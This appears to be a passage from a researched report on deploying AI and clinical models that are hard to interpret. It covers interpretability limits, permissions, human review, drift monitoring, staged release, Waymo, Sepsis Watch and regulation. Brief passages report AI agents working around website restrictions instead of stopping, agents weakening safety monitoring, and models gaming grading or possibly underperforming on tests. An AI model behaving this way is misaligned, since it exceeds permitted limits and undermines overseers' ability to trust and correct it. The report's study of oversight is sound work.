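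Replies to Nanda's post discussed this objection. One person suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they try to explain. A third argued that researchers do not need to prove that deception is absent, because it would be enough to know whether it is common and rising or rare and falling from one model to the next. That is a more modest requirement, but it is doubtful that the measurement would work on models that are good at hiding deception.

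Nanda proposes combining many imperfect methods, including interpretability. How much this helps depends on whether the methods miss the same faults. Suppose tests of behaviour catch 80% of dangerous faults and a probe catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, only 8% of the faults escape both. If the probe catches only faults that the tests would have caught anyway, 20% still escape. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough meaning of "highly reliable". Reaching that would take five methods, even if each caught 80% of faults and they failed independently.

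His team at Google DeepMind has changed its work to match. In December 2025 it announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to narrower problems where it can measure success. It was disappointed with progress on the more ambitious work, including its own, and said most existing techniques work poorly on large models, agents and long chains of thought. The team now starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and tries something more complex only if those fail. It still considers full reverse-engineering one of several reasonable bets.

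Orgad and colleagues take a position between these two, arguing that no one can fully establish what a model is aiming at without looking inside it. But they also say that using interpretability to verify that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is largely an unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public. Simpler methods also often outperform interpretability methods in direct comparisons. In one benchmark they cite, for example, prompting and further training were often better at steering a model's behaviour.

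Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had long focused mainly on fully understanding how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He cites less readable chains of thought as one reason looking inside models has become more urgent, which supports Amodei's case for the research. But the successes so far consist of finding particular faults, as with Sonnet 4.5, and none comes close to showing that a model has no faults. Nanda's view of what engineers can soon expect from these tools is therefore better supported than Amodei's.

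### The evidence in release assessments

AI companies now publish such evidence in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Lindsey's point about Mythos 5.2 comes from the system card that Anthropic published for both that model and Claude Fable 5.2. The finding limits what an assessor can conclude from other results, because a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence about a model that can solve more problems without one. The finding does not show that the model does anything wrong. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra limits an assessor's conclusions for the same reason.

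Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) presents its results on penalised reasoning and its assessment of the model's alignment in the chapter on loss of control. Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks considers whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These findings are mostly about behaviour, and Google's results on test recognition and unstated shortcuts help a reader judge how far to believe them.

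Companies also use internal evidence after something has gone wrong. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has put significant effort into investigating incidents, such as the one at the UK AI Security Institute, whose cause often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator knows which action to explain and can compare the model's internal state at that moment with its state in similar runs where it behaved well. An assessor deciding whether to release a model has no specific action to explain and has to look for failures that have not happened yet.

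## Limiting what the model may do and watching it in use

Even after testing a model, studying its explanations and measuring its internal activity, a team may not know when the model will fail. The team can still limit the damage. Restricting the model's tasks makes some failures rarer, restricting its permissions makes them less harmful, and review and monitoring make it more likely that someone catches them. Most of these measures work even if nobody understands the model. For example, an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whatever happens inside the network.

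### Narrow tasks and few permissions

A team usually starts by deciding which cases the model will handle. A hospital could use a pneumonia model only for adults with complete blood results and leave everyone else to a doctor. This reduces failures on unfamiliar inputs, such as a child's record when the training data covered only adults. The model can still fail on permitted cases, and could give a dangerously low risk score to a 40-year-old asthmatic with complete results. Software or staff must also be able to check that a case is within the limit before the model runs, which is easy when the limit is a patient's age but much harder when it is meant to exclude cases that are unusual in some way nobody has described.

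The team then limits what the model can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in full use or in a final pilot. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in a company's online services and proposes a repair, and engineers decide whether to carry it out. Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy or simulation of the real system. One agent rewrites old code there, and the changes reach the real system only after they pass automatic tests. Another team let its agent use only a limited set of commands that the team had written.

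Permissions can stop harmful actions that nobody foresaw, because the team lists what the agent may do and blocks the rest. They don't prevent wrong answers, such as a false bug report that an engineer may act on. A read-only agent can also reveal what it reads, and in a survey that Pan and colleagues ran alongside the interviews, 69% of deployed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Permissions can also have gaps. One interviewed team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

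Instructing a model not to do something is a weaker limit than withholding the permission to do it, because the model may not follow the instruction. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

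Without an internet connection, the model cannot affect an outside website, even if Anthropic never finds out why it behaved as it did. But Anthropic imposed this limit only after the unexpected behaviour. An evaluation without internet access also reveals less about how a model will behave when it has access.

### Uncertain cases and fallback systems

A model with few permissions can still make wrong decisions within them, so many teams refer a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. This review can catch only the mistakes the model makes with low confidence, so how many it catches depends on how reliably the model is less confident when it is wrong.

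Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. The team sends the 1,000 least confident answers to reviewers, who catch 80% of the errors they see.

| Invented example | Confidence separates errors well | Confidence is no better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,000 referred answers | 300 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 240 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 260 | 460 |

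The reviewers do the same amount of work in both columns. Even when confidence is a good guide, 200 of the 9,000 unchecked answers are wrong. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a second language model to grade the agent's answers. Experts then check the low-graded answers and a random sample of the high-graded ones. In the invented example, a random 2% of the unchecked answers would include about four of the errors. Checking them would prevent little harm, but it would probably show the team that the model makes confident mistakes.

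A fallback is a simpler system that takes over when the model stops working, returns an impossible value or receives an input outside its range. A hospital might return to a paper scoring rule, and a company might transfer customers from an AI agent to a fixed program or an employee. Fallbacks limit the harm from visible failures, but a plausible wrong answer doesn't trigger the switch.

The fallback also needs enough capacity. If staff normally handle 5% of cases, switching off the model multiplies their caseload by 20. A new version of a model can also make a fallback necessary. One team in the interviews keeps older language models running beside newer ones, because an upgrade can break an agent built around the previous model's behaviour.

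### Releasing the model in stages

In a staged release, a team gives the model to a few users or places and expands only if the results are good. This limits the harm from faults too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a fault affects one case in 1,000. If the first stage covers 3,000 cases, there is a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once, and on average it affects three people. If the team had started with a million cases, the fault would have affected about 1,000.

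The first stage helps only if somebody recognises the failure and the first users resemble the later ones. Teams in the interviews often release an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are available to correct them. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents mainly served employees. But employees know the company's products and vocabulary, so a trial with them may not reveal how the agent will handle a confused customer.

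### Logs and drift alarms

Once the model is in use, the team logs each input, the model's version, its output and what people did with that output. The log helps to contain later failures, though it does not prevent the first. Engineers can search it for other affected cases, correct them, and test a repair on the inputs that caused the failure. They should keep the log where the model cannot change it, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

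A drift alarm compares recent inputs with earlier ones and warns the team if the mix has changed. It can work before anyone knows whether the model's predictions were right, which matters for a loan model, for example, because borrowers may default years later. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides an input, or the model's score, into ranges and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

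Here eᵢ is the expected share of cases in range i, often taken from the training data, and aᵢ is the actual share in recent use. No term can be negative, because the two factors always have the same sign. Suppose 80% of the patients in the training data were under 75, but only 60% of recent patients are.

| Age | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
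| Under 75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.288 | 0.058 |
| 75 or over | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.693 | 0.139 |

The PSI is about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 is a major shift, so 0.20 is a reason to investigate. These thresholds are conventions and do not measure harm, since the model may work just as well for older patients. Small samples can also cause false alarms. With ten ranges and 100 recent cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09.

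A drift alarm helps contain failures that follow a change in the inputs, such as a new type of camera or a different mix of patients. It misses faults that were there from the start. If asthmatics make up 10% of patients before and after deployment, the population stability index for asthma is zero, even if asthmatics are dying because the hospital sends them home. The alarm also misses changes in how an input relates to the outcome. If a hospital stops giving asthmatics intensive care, their records on arrival look the same but their risk goes up.

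The PSI can also miss changes in rare inputs. If a dangerous kind of case rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the PSI is only 0.046. A team that monitors each input separately can also miss a change in how the inputs combine. Suppose half the patients are old and half have low blood pressure. If the two were once unrelated but now always occur together, the PSI for each is still zero.

Teams can also find some of these faults by comparing predictions with outcomes. But outcomes may arrive late, and a harmful model can still score well, as in the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues.

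### Withdrawing the model

The last measure is a way to switch off the model or one of its uses. This contains failures that nobody can explain, because people can stop using a model without knowing what is wrong with it. It works best if the team has decided in advance what evidence will trigger a withdrawal and who can order it, and has practised working without the model.

Teams usually withdraw a model only after it has done some harm, and the amount of harm depends on how long they take to act. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a day and harms one person in every 1,000 cases. It will have harmed ten people if the team notices after a day, and 300 if the team waits for a monthly report. Even a daily report will be late if the harm shows up only in later outcomes. For actions that are hard to reverse, such as making payments or deleting data, a team therefore needs permissions or prior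 approval more than it needs alerts.

### What teams with working agents do

Pan and colleagues also measured how common some of these limits are. They received 306 survey responses and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or a pilot. Because respondents could skip questions, many of these results are based on fewer than 86 answers.

| Practice | Share | Source |
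|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | Survey, 60 answers |
| Fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | Survey, 60 answers |
| People check the outputs | 74% | Survey, 31 answers |
| Another language model grades the outputs | 52% | Survey, 31 answers |
| Fixed rules check the outputs | 42% | Survey, 31 answers |
| People set the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | Interviews, 16 of 20 teams |
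| No formal benchmark | 75% | Interviews, 15 of 20 teams |

Short runs keep errors from building up. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a run of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time. A person who finds a mistake after the run has at most ten steps to redo.

In the paper's survey, 74% of deployed agents used human evaluation, though the figure is imprecise because it is based on 31 answers. The paper says these agents rely primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so it may not be their main one.

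A benchmark here means a set of tasks with known correct answers. The 15 teams without one relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users. Some had little choice, because public data are scarce in regulated fields and customers may each need a different version of the agent. Feedback can also be slow. The team behind an insurance agent learns of some mistakes only when a patient's approval is late or the company loses money. For such teams, limits on the agent partly make up for the tests they cannot run.

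The study cannot show that these limits make agents succeed, because its main results leave out projects that never reached a pilot. Prototypes in the wider survey ran for more steps, which fits the idea that teams tighten the limits before release. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, and teams may allow longer runs now that models are more capable.

### Waymo's cars on city streets and freeways

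Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer public record than most agents. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, which amounts to about 840 fewer injury crashes.

This is stronger evidence than a test score because it is based on injuries on public roads. The comparison depends on an estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that adjustment.

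The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's results by city.

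| City | Fewer injury crashes, according to Waymo | Fewer crashes, according to the IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

Both sources show fewer crashes in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. They roughly agree on the size of the reduction in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but San Francisco has the largest reduction in one and the smallest in the other. This may be because they cover different mileage and probably count different kinds of crash.

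Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, however, so the 82% is not evidence about freeways. Waymo introduced freeway driving in stages. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). By then its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones.

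| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in the Phoenix area pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| May | Waymo suspends freeway driving |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 cars to change their software |
| Late July | Waymo begins to bring back freeway rides |
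| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

The details of the spring incidents come from The Washington Times (2026) and Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Waymo gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

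California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, its reasons were that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working and that, in a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

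Waymo's good record on city streets is compatible with its failures on freeways. The 82% reduction is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people on those streets than human drivers would. The construction-zone entries are evidence of a recurring fault in one kind of situation, which an average would hardly reveal. Even if all 16 entries in the table had caused injury crashes and counted towards the total, the reduction would still have been about 81%.

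Waymo said that neither the spring nor the November incidents caused collisions or injuries. But if the entries were independent, 16 without a collision are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 17% per entry. The entries probably weren't independent, because the cars share software and several made the same mistake on the same day, so the true risk could be higher than that.

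The operating limits worked fairly well. California could bar the cars from freeways without stopping the whole service because Waymo can switch off freeway driving separately. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. Waymo also still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

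Finding and repairing the fault went less well. After the first entry on 11 April, Waymo's cars entered construction zones twelve more times before the company suspended freeway driving. A little over three months later, after the software changes and a gradual return to freeways, cars entered another construction zone. A repair that works for past incidents may not work at the next closure, where the signs, cones and lanes may differ. California will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo could meet that condition with evidence of how the cars behave, even if nobody can explain every decision the software makes.

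Monitoring data can also go out of date. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its long safety record partly describes older versions. He also pointed out that remote staff help the cars when they run into problems. The record therefore reflects the cars and their human support together.

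### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Human review works only if reviewers have enough time and judge the machine's work critically. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026 AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

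| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total also grew. For every 1,000 pull requests in the earlier period, the company later had 3,100. The number with a written human comment rose from 390 to about 650, so people were reviewing more pull requests in detail. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 110 to about 990.

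The study is better evidence that reviewers were overloaded than that they deferred to the AI. A reviewer who approves code without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked at it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. This suggests that reviewers did not simply approve AI code without checking it.

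The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But code can contain a security hole or be hard to maintain for years before anyone reverses it. There were also more pull requests in total, so the same number of reversals would be a smaller share. The results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI, and other companies may get different results.

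Automated review can catch some faults in code that people no longer have time to read. But it adds little protection if the AI reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more.

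A team can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones among the cases they check. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their catch rate is about 60%, although with so few planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Repeating the test as the workload grows would show whether the rate is falling, before users or patients come to harm.

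## Deciding whether to deploy

Tests, explanations and monitoring plans provide evidence about a model, but someone still has to decide whether to use it, use something else or use no model. A simple first step is to estimate how much harm each choice would do.

### When the opaque model is worth its risk

Suppose a hospital has two models for detecting a dangerous condition. In tests on 10,000 patients, the opaque model misses 40 cases and the interpretable one misses 50. The hospital also thinks there is a probability q that the opaque model has a hidden fault, which would add 60 misses per 10,000 patients in use. If the interpretable model has no such fault, the opaque model is better on average only if

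40 + 60q < 50, so q < 10/60 = 1/6

Now suppose the hospital would notice and repair the fault after a third of the patients. The extra misses fall from 60 to 20, and the limit on q rises to 10/20, or 1/2.

| Probability of a hidden fault (q) | Opaque model, no monitoring | Opaque model, monitoring | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 10% | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| 25% | 55 | 45 | 50 |
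| 50% | 70 | 50 | 50 |

Monitoring helps this much only if the hospital finds out about the cases the model misses. If staff learned of every miss, they would count about 33 among the first 3,333 patients if the model were faulty and 13 if it were sound, a difference that would hardly ever arise by chance. If they learned of only one miss in ten, they would count about three instead of one and could easily overlook the fault.

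The choice also depends on what would happen without any model. Suppose doctors working alone would miss 60 cases. At q = 25%, the unmonitored opaque model would miss an expected 55, more than the interpretable model but fewer than the doctors. A hospital with both models should then choose the interpretable one, but a hospital with only the opaque model would do better to use it.

### Why q is hard to estimate

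A particular model either has the fault or does not, so q measures how strongly the team should suspect that it does. A natural starting estimate for q is the share of similar models that turned out to have serious faults, although that share leaves out faults nobody found.

The size of the fault matters as much as its probability. Caruana's claim that every medical model has learned half a dozen wrong things would put q close to 1 if faults of any size counted, but a fault that adds fewer than ten misses cannot cancel the opaque model's advantage even if it is certain. A fault that adds 600 misses would cancel it at a probability of 1/60.

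Experience at other hospitals is only a partial guide. The results for Epic's updated sepsis model varied so much between sites that Wong and colleagues advised each institution to run its own validation study.

A test that finds no fault should lower q, but by how much depends on d, the chance that the test would have caught the fault. If the test never raises a false alarm, then

q after a clean test = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

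If q starts at 30%, a clean result lowers it to about 8% when the test catches 80% of such faults, but only to 23% when it catches 30%. To bring q below 1/6, the test has to catch more than about 53% of them. A held-out test from the same records catches no faults caused by confounding, so a good score leaves q for those faults at 30%. Data from other hospitals, invented cases and explanations can each lower q for the kinds of fault they can reveal. A randomised trial of doctors using the model gives better evidence than any of these because it measures the harm directly, without requiring a guess at q.

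A team does not have to agree on an exact value for q. Engineers who put it at 2% and 12% would both choose the opaque model. If they put it at 10% and 25% and the hospital lacks good monitoring, they would choose different models, so another test is worth paying for.

### Who bears the harm, and faults in the simpler model

At q = 1/6, the expected number of misses is 50 for both models. The interpretable model reliably misses about 50 cases, while the opaque one has five chances in six of missing 40 and one chance in six of missing 100. A hospital might reasonably prefer the interpretable model because its number of misses is more predictable.

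The extra misses may also fall on one group. If all 60 occur among 600 patients with asthma, the fault harms one asthmatic in ten, while the opaque model's better accuracy helps about one patient in 1,000. The asthmatics had no part in the decision, and the people who approved the model do not bear the harm. An average across all patients does not show this concentration of harm. A committee may therefore require that no group do worse than it would under the interpretable model, but it can enforce that rule only for groups it has thought to check.

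The interpretable model may have hidden faults too. If it has a probability r of a fault that also adds 60 misses, the opaque model is better when

40 + 60q < 50 + 60r, so q − r < 1/6

When r is 10%, the opaque model is the better choice until q reaches about 27%. Readability lowers r only if someone reads the model and corrects what they find. If both models learned the same fault from the same records and nobody corrects it, the opaque model misses 100 cases and the readable one misses 110. Both do much worse than the doctors, who would have missed 60 working alone.

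### Sepsis Watch at Duke

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital's emergency department began using Sepsis Watch, an opaque neural network that estimates every hour how likely each adult patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), written by people who helped build or study the system, explains why interpretability was not a priority. Experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis, its causes are poorly understood, and the standard treatment is the same whatever the cause. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinical leaders cared most about the share of flagged patients who really had sepsis, and that they were willing to give up interpretability to raise it. That share was 20% at the threshold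 they chose.

The team had learned from an earlier warning system that showed pop-ups more than 100 times a day for some patients. Staff cancelled 86% of those alerts. With Sepsis Watch, a specially trained nurse sees the alerts, reads the patient's record and phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat.

To earn clinicians' reliance, the team gave them evidence about the model and some control over its use:

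- Clinicians helped choose the data, the alert threshold and the design of the screen.
- The model ran silently for three months. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, and the team limited alerts to about four an hour so that one nurse could handle them.
- The team presented individual cases at staff meetings, including the model's failures.
- A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on drug labels, listed the model's uses, test results and limits. It told staff that the model was not interpretable, that they should not use it in intensive care without further evaluation, and when they should stop using it.
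- The team registered a trial in advance, set targets and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. An outside board oversaw safety, and a committee of hospital staff met monthly to review problems.

This took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees, which many hospitals could not spare. Most of these steps would have exposed a bad model, so they are a sound basis for trust, but others could have won trust for a bad model too. For example, the team relied on respected clinicians to promote the tool to their colleagues and never used the term "artificial intelligence" when presenting it.

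For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven physicians a few months after the launch. The nurses generally considered the model accurate, while the physicians trusted it less. Some physicians wanted to know why it had flagged a patient, and the nurses could not tell them. Several also asked for evidence of its performance, in the form of feedback on cases that they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. The interviews may make the system look better than it was, since four of the 15 participants had helped develop it.

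One physician suspected a fault from the model's behaviour alone. He said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour later. The model's inputs did include actions doctors take when they already suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics, because these made its predictions more accurate. As with Epic's original sepsis model, an alert prompted by a doctor's own suspicion can count as a correct prediction but gives the doctor little new information.

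### Whether Sepsis Watch helped patients

The trial's main outcome was bundle compliance, which is how often patients received all recommended sepsis tests and treatments on time. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports preliminary figures of 28% before launch and 63% in roughly the first five months afterward. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says compliance with the part of the bundle due within three hours doubled.

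This is a large improvement, but the neural network may not be the main cause. Duke's clinicians thought that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, so the system also helps nurses track whether each patient has received every treatment. A simpler model with the same nurses and phone calls might have done as well. The trial could not separate the effect of the neural network from that of the follow-up, because it compared the hospital before and after the launch. Sendak and colleagues had considered randomising patients but worried that training staff on the system would also change how they treated the comparison patients.

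Better compliance also does not prove that more patients survived. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, a study of 590 patients, found that compliance was no longer linked to lower mortality once the researchers adjusted for how complicated each case was. In the six months from March 2018, 122 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department died in hospital, about 20 a month. The Duke institute had estimated that early warnings could save eight lives a month. That would be about 40% of those deaths, although the estimate may also cover patients elsewhere in the hospital.

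The Sepsis Watch trial ended in July 2019 with 32,003 participants, according to BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) states that nobody had yet reported whether Sepsis Watch improved outcomes such as survival.

There is better evidence that the model's predictions work elsewhere. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by another health system, Summa Health, and found AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960. Several of the researchers had built the model. Like other tests of prediction, the study did not measure whether patients benefited.

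The best evidence that an opaque sepsis model can save lives comes from a different model, a neural network called COMPOSER. It gives no score when a patient's data look too unlike its training cases. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 sepsis patients treated before and after two San Diego emergency departments introduced it. Afterward, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical analysis predicted without COMPOSER, a difference of about 22 deaths over five months.

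That estimate depends heavily on the prediction. The death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so more than half of the 1.9-point reduction comes from a rise that the analysis predicted but nobody observed. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison group from the same period. The result is encouraging, but confirming it would require a randomised trial.

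Duke's decision to launch Sepsis Watch was reasonable because a physician judged every case and the team had planned how to detect problems and how to stop using the system. The published evidence indicates that the model was accurate and that care improved after the launch, but it does not establish that Sepsis Watch saved lives.

### What outside rules require

Laws and regulators' guidance can limit the choice. Some require reasons for a decision, others mainly require evidence that the model works.

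| Rule or guidance | Explanation | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (2026) | Optional, as one way to assess a model | Recommended |
| US rules on credit refusals | Required: specific reasons for each refusal | Not part of the duty to give reasons |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required: enough for users to interpret the output | Required |
| US rules for medical devices | Not generally required | Normally required |

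In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that had asked banks to have independent staff validate their models. The new guidance still recommends critical review by experts with enough independence and authority to get changes made. Under the new guidance, banks should normally validate a model before first using it, compare its output with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. To judge whether a model's design is sound, they may use measures of interpretability or compare it with other models. They should also validate models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

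The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe or illegal practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, so a bank using a language model to make payments has to choose its own controls. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such models.

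The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific main reasons, so telling them only that their score was too low is not enough. The lender does not have to explain the whole model, but the reasons it gives must be the ones that actually led to the refusal. These are difficult to identify with an opaque model, because explanation methods can disagree. A lender can avoid the problem by using an additive model, where it can see how much each factor lowered the score.

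The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system, which must also be suitably accurate and robust. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. None of these rules requires anyone to follow every calculation, so a well-documented opaque model could probably comply.

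Most of these duties do not apply yet. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

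**Medical devices in the United States.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the maker of a new medical device to show that the device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An opaque model can meet either standard. epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins in May 2026 and that hospitals using it had seen fewer deaths and shorter stays.

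An explanation can also matter legally. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from the medical device rules if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Duke team worked with regulatory officials so that Sepsis Watch would count as decision support rather than as a diagnostic device. A hospital introducing an unexplained risk score today should check early whether clinicians can review the basis for the score, because if they cannot, the software may need FDA review.

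### Four possible decisions and their records

A team that has weighed the harms and checked the rules can refuse the model, replace it, restrict it or release it with monitoring. The Pittsburgh team refused its neural network and replaced it with readable models, and California restricted Waymo's cars to surface streets. Duke combined restriction with monitoring. A reviewer who did not help build the model should be able to find out what the team knew and why it made each decision.

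| Decision | When it makes sense | What the reviewer should find |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The model would probably do more harm than current practice | Known and suspected faults, expected harm with and without the model, and what evidence would reopen the question |
| Replace | A simpler model is nearly as good, or better once hidden faults count | Both models' results on the same cases, who inspected the simpler model, and what they changed |
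| Restrict | The evidence is good only for some cases or actions | Permitted uses, the evidence for each, how the team enforces the limits, and what would justify relaxing them |
| Release with monitoring | The expected benefit outweighs the harm, and staff can detect failures and stop them | Test and silent-trial results, warning thresholds, who can switch the model off, the fallback, and the date of the next review |

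Duke's Model Facts sheet is a useful starting point for such a record because it puts the test results beside the warnings and the reasons to stop using the model. It lists an AUC of 0.882 on held-out patients and 0.943 on patients from a later period. The team wrote "TBD" next to "Prospective", where results from live use belong. Readers can see what evidence was missing at the time, but somebody has to add the results later.

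The record should also include the estimates behind the decision, so that others can challenge them. In the invented example, suppose the hospital puts q at 25% and releases the opaque model because monitoring lowers the expected misses from 55 to 45. That decision depends on staff noticing the fault after a third of the patients, and a reviewer should ask for evidence that they can. If a drill shows that they would need twice as long, the extra misses rise from 20 to 40, the expected total rises to 50, and the opaque model loses its advantage.
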